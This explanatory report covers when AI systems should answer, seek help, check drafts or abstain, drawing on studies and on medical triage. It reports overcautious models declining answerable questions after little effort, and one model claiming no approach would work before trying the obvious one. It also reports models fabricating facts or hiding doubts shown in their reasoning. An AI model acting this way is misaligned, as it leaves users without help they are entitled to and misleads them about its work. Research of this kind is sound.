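A threshold applies to the model's estimate of $p$, which may be wrong. If a model overestimates its chance of being right by ten percentage points, a 75% threshold works like a 65% one. The model then answers directly when its true chance is between 65% and 75%, although it should escalate those cases. If a mistake carries a loss of 4 and getting help a loss of 1, a direct answer with a true chance of 70% has an expected loss of 1.2, against 1 for getting help. The extra loss per case is small near the threshold and grows with the size of the bias. An underconfident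 model wastes help by escalating cases it could handle.

To estimate how confident the models were, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy statistic from the prompts and recorded how often each model handed over. They then found the stated accuracy at which the same model had handed over equally often. This inferred confidence was higher than the model's actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). The method assumes that removing the statistic changes only the model's confidence. But a model might also hand over less often simply because the prompt no longer mentions any chance of error, which would make it look overconfident.

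A constant bias is easy to correct. If a model is always ten points too confident, the developer can set the threshold at 85% instead of 75%. GPT-5-mini's errors were harder to correct because they varied in direction. Its inferred confidence was as much as 38 points too low for some loan applications and 27 points too high for some comments, even though its average confidence (80%) was close to its average accuracy (78%). Raising the threshold would compensate for the overconfidence but worsen the effect of the underconfidence.

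Setting separate thresholds for different kinds of case can help. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not the best rule when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It reports better results on satellite and other remote-sensing images with a different threshold for each class. A developer could similarly measure a model's accuracy on questions about drug doses and questions about history, then set a threshold for each.

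Shaikh goes further and argues that better calibration matters more than a cleverer routing method. The argument rests on a proof that the size of the calibration errors sets an upper limit on how much a policy can lose compared with the ideal one. Simulations agreed with the proof, but the claim has only been lightly tested in practice. The one test on real models used a single pair of coding models and confirmed two of three predictions.

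### Can a model learn to use the right threshold?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a mistake was four times as bad as a handover. Given that ratio, a model should answer without help only when it is more than 75% sure it is right. They also tested the models with more time to reason. The table shows how often each model followed the 75% rule.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
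| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The combination worked best for both models. Without reasoning, stating the costs made almost no difference to Qwen's score but raised GPT-5-mini's by 11 points, so the paper's introduction is wrong to say that cost statements alone have no effect. The models couldn't know which threshold the researchers would use, so the low scores in the first row don't show bad judgement.

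Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen examples, did better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju taught Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the prompt, work out the error rate, multiply it by how many times worse a mistake was than handing over, and hand over if the result was above 1. If accuracy is 91% and a mistake is four times as bad as handing over, the result is 0.36, so the model should act. The trained model made the right choice almost every time, including on the film predictions, which were not in its training.

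That result depended on the prompt stating the model's accuracy. Without it, the model made up a figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from the wrong number. Its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when a mistake counted as four times as bad as a handover. The overall score stayed high because extreme penalties make the choice easy. If a mistake is 50 times as bad as a handover, the threshold is 98%, and the model should hand over nearly everything whether its accuracy is 75% or 85%. The training taught the model to apply a threshold, but it still couldn't estimate its own accuracy, and prompts in ordinary use won't include that number.

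### How trauma services set the trade-off

Ambulance crews make a comparable choice when they decide whether to take an injured patient to an ordinary hospital or to a trauma centre, which has specialist teams for serious injuries. One US study found that seriously injured adults were 20% less likely to die in hospital if they went to a top-level trauma centre. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives the targets that US trauma systems use, which are at most 5% undertriage and at most 35% overtriage. Trauma systems accept more overtriage to avoid deaths.

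Undertriage here is the share of seriously injured patients who go to an ordinary hospital, so a 5% target means 95% sensitivity. The 3.3% undertriage rate in California is a share of all visits, so it can't be compared with this target.

Trauma systems mostly miss the undertriage target. Newgard and colleagues cite a review that found undertriage rates of 14% to 34% and overtriage rates of 12% to 31%. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022), revised in July 2025, requires trauma centres to monitor both kinds of error in calling out their trauma teams.

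Greater caution alone may not be enough to reach the targets. In *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2026) applied 22 sets of triage criteria to the ambulance records of 2,607 injured adults in England. The most sensitive set identified 72% of patients with major trauma and wrongly flagged 24% of those without it. The study left out ambulance crews' own judgement, which may improve sensitivity.

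Overtriage can harm patients by filling trauma centres. Only 3.1% of the injured patients in the English study had major trauma, so about 13 of every 14 patients flagged by the most sensitive criteria would not have it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several UK ambulance services, including London's, changed their criteria to avoid overwhelming trauma centres. They kept the new criteria afterwards, according to *‘Endless variation on a theme’*, an analysis of trauma triage tools.

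### Why 8.7 false alarms per miss is not a price

Nurses in California overtriaged about 8.7 visits for every one they undertriaged. This ratio counts every error, including patients whose level would have been the same under any sensible threshold, so it doesn't show that the hospitals consider one miss as bad as 8.7 false alarms. For example, even a cautious nurse would miss a hidden haemorrhage in a patient who looks perfectly well. We can infer how a service weighs the two errors only from borderline cases, where a slightly different threshold would change the patient's level.

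*An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries* (Pollard, Fuller and colleagues, 2022) compared nine triage tools from an American study. The table uses the accuracy listed there for four of the tools to calculate what would happen to 1,000 injured patients, 91 of them severely injured.

| Sensitivity / specificity | Severely injured patients missed | Patients overtriaged | Overtriaged per miss | Extra overtriaged per extra patient caught, compared with the row above |
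|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64.2% / 76.1% | 33 | 217 | 7 | |
| 87.5% / 62.8% | 11 | 338 | 30 | 6 |
| 90.4% / 58.4% | 9 | 378 | 43 | 15 |
| 94.8% / 18.7% | 5 | 739 | 156 | 90 |

Suppose a service knows these figures and chooses the tool with 87.5% sensitivity. It has accepted about 6 more false alarms for each extra patient caught, and rejected the next tool, which would have added 15 for each extra patient. It therefore treats one miss as being as bad as somewhere between 6 and 15 false alarms, although it overtriages 30 patients for each one it misses.

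The overall ratio also depends on how common serious cases are and how well staff can recognise them. *Optimal Approach to Improving Trauma Triage Decisions* (2012) separates doctors' willingness to transfer patients to a trauma centre from their ability to identify the patients who need it. Better recognition reduces both missed transfers and unnecessary ones without changing how doctors weigh the two errors. In the study's model, improving recognition had a 62% chance of being the best value for money if a year of healthy life is worth $100,000.

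For the same reason, a log with nine needless searches for every missed one doesn't show how many needless searches an AI developer would accept to prevent one mistake. The developer could measure the marginal tradeoff by raising the threshold slightly on a test set and counting the extra needless searches and the extra mistakes prevented.

### When there isn't enough help to go round

A fixed threshold treats each request separately. If a system can make only a few tool calls, or has only a few people to hand requests to, it has to compare requests with one another. Suppose each call costs 1 and the system has these three requests:

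| Request | Right unaided ($p$) | Right with help ($q$) | Loss from a mistake ($L$) | Gain from help, $(q-p)L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose of a medicine | 80% | 90% | 100 | 10 |
| Year a film came out | 40% | 90% | 10 | 5 |
| Effect of an obscure contract clause | 30% | 35% | 100 | 5 |

All three requests should get a call if calls are unlimited. If the system can make only one, it should use it for the question about the medicine, even though the model is most likely to get that question right. Ranking requests by confidence alone would give the call to the request about the contract, where it would do half as much good.

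Wu and colleagues likewise define the best use of a limited number of calls as making those with the largest gains, although they weight every question equally. The models they tested made worse choices as the limit rose. A system that handles requests as they arrive can't rank those it hasn't seen yet, but its developer can raise $c$ to reflect the gain the call could bring on another request. If a typical call would otherwise bring a gain of 8, $c$ is effectively 8, and only the medicine question still qualifies for a call.

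Needless escalations to people also create queues. Suppose one reviewer can handle an average of 10 requests an hour and an average of 9 arrive. Under the simplest queueing model, which assumes that arrivals and handling times vary randomly, each request waits an average of 54 minutes before the reviewer starts on it. If three of those nine didn't need a person and the system stopped sending them, the average wait would fall to 9 minutes. The wait falls by a larger proportion than the workload because a reviewer who is nearly always busy has little chance to catch up.

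The reviewer could take urgent requests first, as emergency departments do. But this works only if the system can tell which requests are urgent, and a system that escalates many requests needlessly may be unable to do that.

### Can anyone put a price on a mistake?

The calculation needs a value for $L$, and an obvious objection is that nobody can say how many minutes of a reviewer's time a poisoned patient is worth. Triage services often leave the question open. According to the analysis that reported London's change, the trauma triage tools it covered had no stated target for the balance between missed patients and false alarms.

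Any confidence threshold for answering without help implies a judgment about how much worse a mistake is than an escalation. If the help is always right, a 95% threshold treats a mistake as 20 times as bad as an escalation, and a 99% threshold treats it as 100 times as bad. If the developer never chooses a threshold, the model's default behavior still implies a ratio. GPT-5-mini's default, for example, treats one mistake as being as bad as 2.1 escalations.

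*Cost-Effectiveness of Field Trauma Triage among Injured Adults* uses data on 79,937 patients in the western United States to compare current practice with a more sensitive strategy and a less sensitive one. The more sensitive strategy would save 3.7 more lives a year in a trauma system and cost $8.78 million, or about $2.4 million per life. The less sensitive one would lose 5.2 lives and save $781,616, or about $150,000 per life. Anyone who knows these figures and keeps the current practice values a life at between $150,000 and $2.4 million. The more sensitive strategy overtriaged far more patients than the national target allows, so a more accurate tool could save those lives for less.

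Deciding when a system can skip a check requires putting a price on wrong answers, but that doesn't settle which price is right or who should choose it. The person harmed by a wrong answer usually isn't the one who saves money when a system skips a check.

A rough estimate of the loss from a mistake, $L$, is sometimes enough. With $q=0.9$ and $c=5$, the threshold is 80% if $L$ is 50 and 87.5% if it is 200, so a fourfold disagreement about the loss moves the threshold by only 7.5 points. However large the loss, the threshold never exceeds 90%, because there is no reason to escalate when the model is more likely to be right than the help. In such cases, errors in $p$ and $q$ may matter more than the exact value of $L$.

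In other cases, the price changes the decision. English health authorities usually pay between £20,000 and £30,000 for each extra year of healthy life. Pollard and colleagues found that a trauma triage tool that identifies only 28.4% of severely injured patients is the better choice at the lower figure, while one that identifies 87.5% is better towards the top of the range.

People who disagree about the price can still use the same evidence. Fuller and colleagues took the four sets of criteria with the best trade-offs between sensitivity and specificity and scored them at many different prices, using a measure called net benefit:

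$$\text{net benefit}=\text{sensitivity}\times\pi-(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\pi)\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of patients with major trauma, and $t$ is the lowest probability of major trauma at which sending a patient to a trauma centre is worthwhile. Someone who would accept nine false alarms to find one such patient has a $t$ of 10%, so each false alarm offsets a ninth of the benefit of finding one. For anyone willing to accept between 6 and 16 false alarms per patient found, the best of the four sets identified only 37% of patients with major trauma but wrongly flagged just 5% of the others. An AI developer could publish the same kind of comparison for several routing policies, so that a hospital and a trivia app could each choose one based on how harmful each kind of error would be.

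## When is checking an answer worth the cost?

A system can get help before it answers, or draft an answer and check it afterwards. Help shapes the answer, so bad help can spoil an answer that would have been right, as the football pages did with "Sky Blue". A check leaves the draft alone unless it finds a problem. It can also draw on more information, because the claims it examines don't exist yet when a system decides whether to search.

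Checks take time and money, and they raise false alarms. The same check can be well worth running when one draft in ten is wrong but a waste when only one in fifty is. Which steps are checked also matters. In one test of a coding agent, checking 4% of its steps did at least as well as checking all of them, at little more than half the cost.

### What a check is worth

The expected value of a check is the loss it prevents, minus the harm from its false alarms, minus its price. Suppose a share $e$ of drafts are wrong and the check catches a share $d$ of those. Each wrong answer that reaches the user causes a loss $L$. The check also flags a share $f$ of the correct drafts, each false alarm does harm $H$, and each check costs $c$. The value per draft is

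$$V=e\,d\,L-(1-e)\,f\,H-c$$

The table uses a check that catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of correct drafts. A wrong answer costs 100, a false alarm 20 and a check 2.

| | 10% of drafts wrong | 2% of drafts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | 0.10 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 | 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 |
| Harm from false alarms | 0.90 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.9 | 0.98 × 0.05 × 20 ≈ 1 |
| Price of the check | 2 | 2 |
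| Value per draft | 5.1 | −1.4 |

This check breaks even when 3.7% of drafts are wrong. A perfect check would break even at 2%, where it would prevent a loss of 2 and cost 2. The formula assumes that somebody fixes or withholds every wrong answer the check catches. If half the fixes fail, the value of checking at a 10% error rate drops from 5.1 to 1.1.

As with urgent codes in triage, a smaller share of alarms are real when errors are rare. The share is 64% when 10% of drafts are wrong and 25% when 2% are. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation-checking tools, similarly concludes that checking with a language model, which costs about a hundred times as much as using simple rule-based tools, is worthwhile mainly where bad citations are common or people filter out the false alarms.

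A high catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a checker that flags everything catches every error. *FinVerBench* (2026) describes 14 runs in which language models looked for errors in financial statements. In seven of them, the model flagged every statement, correct or not. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, found all 62 errors and raised no false alarms on 43 clean statements. With the costs above and a 10% error rate, a checker that flags everything is worth −10 per draft, while a perfect one is worth 8.

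Overall accuracy can also hide the difference. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compares two systems that check whether documents support a claim. Their overall scores were within 0.6 points of each other, but one approved 23.2% of the unsupported claims and the other 14.1%.

A stronger check is worth using only if the additional loss it prevents exceeds its added cost. In the example, raising the catch rate from 80% to 95% prevents a further loss of 1.5 per draft at a 10% error rate, but only 0.3 at 2%. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for chains of AI agents that pass work to one another. In these chains, a check can catch errors that an agent inherits but not new ones that the agent makes. If each agent introduces an error 5% of the time and nothing is checked, errors build up along the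 chain until nearly every output is wrong. If checks catch 80% of inherited errors, the share of wrong outputs settles at about 6%. Catching 95% lowers it only to about 5%, because most of the remaining errors are new.

### Which steps to check in a long task

A coding agent is a language model that works on software through a series of actions, such as opening a file, editing it or running a test. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) gave 500 real software problems to an agent built on the model MiniMax-M2.7. The agent took about 46 steps per problem. At each step chosen for a check, the model proposed five next actions, compared them and picked one.

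| Steps checked | Share of steps | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| While exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| While writing the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| While testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| While closing the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checking only the closing phase required about two checks per problem and gave the best result. Checking every fifth step required about nine, and the agent solved slightly fewer problems than with no checks.

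When an agent checks its work matters because a check can help only if the agent might otherwise do something worse. Comparing five sensible ways of opening a file gains nothing, since they are about equally good. Timing also affects whether the agent can recover from a mistake. If it makes a bad edit in the middle of a task, a test may fail and give it a chance to fix the edit, but it has no chance to fix errors after the final submission.

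On one problem from a Python library for astronomy, the agent found the right fix in all four attempts, and the reported examples passed. In two of those attempts, while tidying up, it then removed a file that the fix needed, submitted the rest without testing again, and failed. More checks on the earlier steps would not have prevented these failures.

The table alone is weak evidence that timing matters. Each row with checks is a single run, and the gap between checking the closing phase and checking every fifth step is eight problems out of 500. The score without checks is an average of three runs, with a margin of 1.4 points either way. The costs also exclude the second model that labelled each step as exploring, fixing, testing or closing.

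Zou and colleagues then trained a small model to choose which steps to check. It scores each action the agent proposes, and only a low score triggers a request for alternatives. When the small model selected 3.4% of steps for checking, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 77.2% of the problems at 1.09 times the original cost. A second agent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. The DeepSeek result is more convincing because the small model was not trained on DeepSeek's actions and its threshold was not tuned for DeepSeek. Checking every DeepSeek step with an untrained small model doubled the cost and gained nothing. None of these figures include the cost of running the small model.

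Checking can also make a model's results worse. In another version of the test, MiniMax-M2.7 was told that a checker would choose among its proposals, and it had to offer varied ones. It solved only 69% to 70% of the problems, a loss several times larger than any gain in the table.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Another way to decide what to check is to put the same question to several agents and check the answer when the vote is close. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculated when this works, using a mathematical model with assumed error rates, not a trial with real agents.

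In the model, nine agents vote yes or no. In 90% of cases, each agent has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. In the other 10%, something misleads them all, such as a faulty document they have all read, and each has an 80% chance of being wrong. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can overrule the majority. Votes of 5–4 and 6–3 count as close and make up about a quarter of all cases. In the second column below, the shared failures are more severe but no more common. The row for close votes follows from the model's assumptions.

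| | Agents 80% likely to be wrong in a shared failure | Agents 90% likely to be wrong in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Error with no checks | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Error after checking close votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Error after checking as many votes at random | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Error after checking where the expected gain is largest | 7.93% | 6.73% |
| Close votes with a wrong majority | 15.9% | 9.4% |
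| Unanimous votes that are wrong | 10.0% | 24.3% |

Checking close votes works better than checking at random in the first column, but worse in the second. Out of 1,000 cases, the 900 ordinary ones produce about 121 unanimous votes, almost all of them right. In the second column, the 100 shared failures add about 39 unanimous votes that are wrong, so about 39 of the 160 unanimous votes, or 24%, are wrong. Severe failures rarely produce a close vote, so checking only close votes means checking cases that are less likely than average to be wrong.

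If the nine agents each erred 20% of the time, independently of one another, a unanimous vote would be wrong about four times in a million. But when all the agents have relied on the same faulty document, their nine votes are only one piece of evidence, and adding more agents repeats the error without exposing it.

The verifier also needs a different source. If the same failure always misleads the verifier, checking every case in the first column leaves an error rate of 11.80%, slightly higher than without checking. The best rule in the table ranks votes by expected gain, which requires knowing how often each kind of vote is wrong. In practice, a developer would have to estimate these error rates from a sample of answers already marked right or wrong, including unanimous ones.

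Real models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions and 42% on another, about twice the rate expected by chance or higher. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

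At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions. If each question has four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, so the result would not support the paper's inference that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer them.

A checker from another family of models may help. According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), models gain little from checking their own work, partly because they favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. Checkers from other families were often more useful, but the benefit was smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike. Even a checker from another family may make the same mistakes, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* finds that more accurate models share more of their errors.

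### Choosing which answers people review

Reviewers can usually read only a fraction of a system's answers, so the system needs a way to put the answers most likely to be wrong first. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on about 6,100 questions that required calculations from company filings. Three small open models answered 60% to 70% of the questions correctly.

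The simplest signal was the model's judgment of whether its answer was true. Another signal combined that judgment with the probabilities the model had assigned to the words in its answer. Wang also trained probes on the model's activations, reading them either just before the answer or while the model wrote it. The table shows the share of all errors that reviewers would catch by reading the 20% of answers each signal ranked as most suspicious. Random selection would catch 20%. The last column shows the most that any ranking could catch, calculated from each model's error rate.

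| Model | Own verdict | Combined output signals | Probe before the answer | Probe during the answer | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37% | 38% | 38% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32% | 38% | 39% | 44% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 38% | 33% | 38% | 50% |

On Qwen3 and Gemma, the probe run on the answer caught more errors than any other single signal. It caught about 27% of errors when reviewers could read 10% of the answers, and 58% when they could read 30%. On Llama, it did no better than the combined output signals at these levels. On all three models, the probe caught more errors when run on the answer than when run on only the question, which supports checking a draft over predicting errors before there is one.

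If reviewers read the 20% of Qwen3 answers that the probe ranks as most likely to be wrong, about two-thirds of the answers they read would be wrong, compared with 30% if they chose answers at random. About one in five of the unread answers would still be wrong, so reviewing 20% isn't enough to make the rest safe.

The probe's clearest advantage was in catching errors that a model repeats. When a model gave the same answer in eight further attempts, it was wrong 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. Using the probe to choose which 20% of all answers to review caught 40% of Qwen3's repeated errors, while using the model's own verdict caught 23%. For Llama, the figures were 26% and 7%. The combined output signals caught 11% of Llama's repeated errors, so they and the probe caught different errors even though they tied on the total number caught.

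These probes don't transfer well. A probe trained on one set of financial questions did clearly worse on another, often worse than the output signals, so a developer would need marked examples for each new task. When Wang trained and tested probes on the second set, there were too few wrong answers to tell whether the probe helped reviewers. As with the probes for tool need, surface cues may explain part of the success. A probe on a copy of Qwen3 with random weights, and so no learned knowledge, still reached an AUROC of 0.625.

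Any method of ranking answers for checking needs to be compared with random selection at the same budget. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* reports a test in which a cheap system kept the claims it was confident about and passed the rest to a leading language model. This cut the cost to about a third, but passing on random claims for the same money worked about as well, so the saving came from sending fewer claims to the expensive model rather than from choosing them by confidence.

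### When a clinician calls back

In England, call handlers without clinical training answer NHS 111 calls, and a clinician, usually a nurse, then calls back about half of the callers to reassess them. Sexton, Atherton and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*, compared the call handlers' and clinicians' urgency ratings for 98,946 calls. The clinicians lowered the urgency in 74% of calls, raised it in 12% and left it unchanged in 15%. Of the calls first rated as needing care within an hour, they lowered 92%, including 17% that they moved down to self-care. Calls about chest pain and breathlessness had the highest odds of an increase in urgency.

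A clinician who changes a call's urgency level isn't necessarily correcting an error. The clinicians all used the same software, but even leaving out the extremes, the odds of raising a call's urgency were about five times as high for those most inclined to do so as for those least inclined.

*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) linked the same calls to hospital records. The second assessment, by clinicians, removed many false alarms but missed more patients who needed urgent care. Among callers who did not go to an emergency department within a day, call handlers had rated 65.4% as less urgent than "within an hour", and clinicians had rated 97.7% that way. Another 3,003 callers did go and received one of the two most urgent ratings on arrival. Call handlers had rated 52.5% of these callers "within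 an hour", while clinicians had rated only 23.2% at that level or higher.

Some of the improvement in specificity probably arose because patients followed a nurse's advice to go to hospital or stay away, which made the advice look right. The same bias should have made clinicians look better at spotting urgent cases, so the extra misses are harder to dismiss. It is less clear how much those misses mattered, because a patient with a lower rating could still get a same-day appointment. About 1.5% of all callers had a second rating less urgent than "within six hours" and entered hospital within a day. Most of them went home within another day.

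Clinicians also advised home care far more often. In *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025) analysed 972,221 calls. Of the calls with clinician input, 31% ended in advice to care for the child at home, compared with 0.9% of the others. Families who had this advice from a clinician were less likely to go to an emergency department. The two groups of calls may have differed in ways the records don't show, so clinicians may not account for the whole gap.

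Whether a second look mostly raises or lowers the urgency of calls depends heavily on which calls are checked. *Three-quarters of NHS 111 referrals to A&E are unnecessary*, an article in Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, describes a review of 1,474 callers whom call handlers had sent to emergency departments. Family doctors would have sent only 400 of them. In Melbourne, nurses and paramedics reassess emergency calls that seem to need no ambulance. *The appropriateness of low-acuity cases referred for emergency ambulance dispatch* (Eastwood, Morgans and colleagues, 2019) found that these staff sent 27.6% of the calls back for an emergency ambulance. Of the patients sent back whose records were available, paramedics treated 54%, close to the 55.5% for all emergency ambulance cases in the state. The English review could find only unnecessary referrals because every caller in it already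 had an emergency referral. Similarly, a developer who checks only the requests that a system escalated will find needless escalations but miss the requests it should have escalated.

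## When should an AI system ask, refuse or hand over to a person?

An AI system can't resolve every request by looking something up or checking a draft. The user may have left out a fact that the answer depends on, no reliable answer may be available, an answer could help someone do harm, or the decision may belong to somebody else. Researchers often call all responses to these problems "abstention", meaning any reply that doesn't directly answer the question. But the problems need different responses. If a system says "I don't know" when it should have asked a question, it avoids an error but doesn't help the user.

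Current models differ widely in how often they abstain. In one 2026 test, two models almost never abstained, while another abstained on 63% of questions even when the right answer was among the options.

### Four reasons not to answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give after the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The system should ask how much the dog weighs, because the dose depends on its weight.

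Sometimes the user's question is complete, but the system has no reliable answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model without a search engine should have said it didn't know.

The system should refuse other requests that it could answer, because the answer would be dangerous, such as a request for help making a toxin more potent. Finally, it should hand over a case when someone else has the authority or skill needed to deal with it. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that the British bank NatWest built to sort reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. The agent asks questions to classify the case, but directs customers to another channel, such as a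 specialist team's phone line, if they want to stop or show signs of vulnerability.

| Problem | Right route | Error if the system is too ready to answer | Error if it is too cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Ask | Assumes the dog's weight | Asks for the breed, which doesn't change the dose |
| No reliable answer | Say so | Makes up a birthday | Gives up without trying a search that would have found it |
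| Risk of harm | Decline | Helps make the toxin more potent | Refuses to help design a cancer drug because the request mentions proteins |
| Someone else has the authority or skill | Hand over | Keeps questioning a distressed customer | Transfers a customer who only wants a term explained |

Most test sets label a question as unanswerable regardless of which model receives it. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) focuses instead on why a particular model can't answer. If a question depends on a person's weight but doesn't include it, no model can answer, and only the user can supply the missing information. When the user asks for someone's birthday, one model may be able to answer and another may not, and asking the user won't help.

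AbstentionBench shows how easily cases that need different responses can be grouped together. It counts abstaining as correct for six kinds of question: those with no known answer, a false premise, an outdated answer, a subjective answer, missing context or an unclear intention. But a system with a search engine should look up a recent event instead of abstaining.

### A refusal sends the user somewhere

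A triage nurse who can't resolve a call still tells the caller what to do next. Zhou and Li (2026) required the same of language models in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*. If a patient's message had no usable clinical content, the model had to choose a routine appointment and flag the missing information.

A refusal has consequences even if the system doesn't direct the user elsewhere. The user may guess, try a less careful system or give up. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench* that in automated biology research, where one model directs a series of programs, a single refusal can stop the whole process.

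To meet the nurse's standard, a refusal should say what the system won't answer and why, give any part of the answer that is safe and reliable, and tell the user where else to go and how soon. It should also mention any fact that would change the response, much as a nurse explains when to call back. If the user who took 500 mg of paracetamol can't remember when, the system can explain that it can't approve another dose without knowing when they took the last one, give the minimum wait on the label and suggest asking a pharmacist today. It should also tell the user to get urgent medical advice if they may have exceeded the daily limit.

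The reason a system gives for not answering matters because it helps users decide whether to supply a missing fact or stop rewording a question that a policy forbids the system to answer. According to *Abstain-R1* (2026), existing training methods often teach generic refusals or follow-up questions without checking the quality of what comes after the refusal.

A few requests deserve a refusal with no alternative. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, any useful pointer would help them make it, and a detailed reason for refusing may show them how to get round the refusal. The comparison with nursing doesn't hold here, because sending a caller to a doctor doesn't help the caller hurt anyone. The system can still say plainly that it is declining instead of pretending not to know. But if someone asks for a lethal dose of a medicine, the system can withhold the dose and direct that person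 to crisis support.

### Models that answer the unanswerable

AbstentionBench combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on it and found that larger ones were barely better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, often because they made up the missing facts. Their reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but don't state this in their answers.

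These models, including GPT-4o and o1, are now old, and the effect of reasoning may not be permanent. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a change in training that makes reasoning models better at abstaining when a task lacks information.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers score models for encouraging them to guess when unsure. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a model that is 30% sure of an answer earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

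They propose stating a confidence target $t$ with each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess with a chance $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a 75% target, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that guesses when it is 30% sure loses 1.8 points on average, so it does better to admit that it doesn't know.

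The argument shows what scoring rewards, but not how strongly scoring shapes the models that companies release. Scoring doesn't fully determine their behaviour, since recent models don't all guess. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. Each question had two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with another wrong answer. Both versions let the model abstain.

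When the right answer was present, two OpenAI models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra, abstained on 0.2% and 0.0% of questions. Two Gemini models abstained on about 6%, three Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. Astra's rate rose the most, by 11 points.

A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model can detect when every option is wrong. It doesn't prove bad judgement either, because a model that can't work out the answer is right to abstain whether or not the correct option is present. Astra's scores imply that when the right answer was present and it chose an option, it was right about 90% of the time. But after the right answer was removed, it still chose an option, necessarily a wrong one, on about 26% of the questions.

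### Models that decline too much

*EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions about how land has changed over four decades of satellite images. The models can use tools and reply that the evidence is insufficient. On the 12 questions where that was the right reply, ten models each gave it in at least 30 of 36 attempts. But some OpenAI models also gave it to many answerable questions. The table covers 41 questions that involve recognising something and need a map. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

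| Model | Abstained | Right when it answered | Right, of all attempts | Wrong, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.5% | 98.0% | 41% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.3% | 92.4% | 50% | 4% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66.7% | 85.4% | 28% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8.1% | 77.9% | 72% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.9% | 75.9% | 69% | 22% |

GPT-6 Astra abstains more readily than GPT-6 Sol. If abstaining does neither good nor harm, Astra is the better choice only when a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good, as it often would in medicine.

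But much of the caution was avoidable. The three cautious models typically made only two or three tool calls before giving up on a recognition question, and mostly hadn't looked at an image. GPT-6 Astra reported that no approach would work before it had tried the obvious one. It gave up on 25 recognition questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time.

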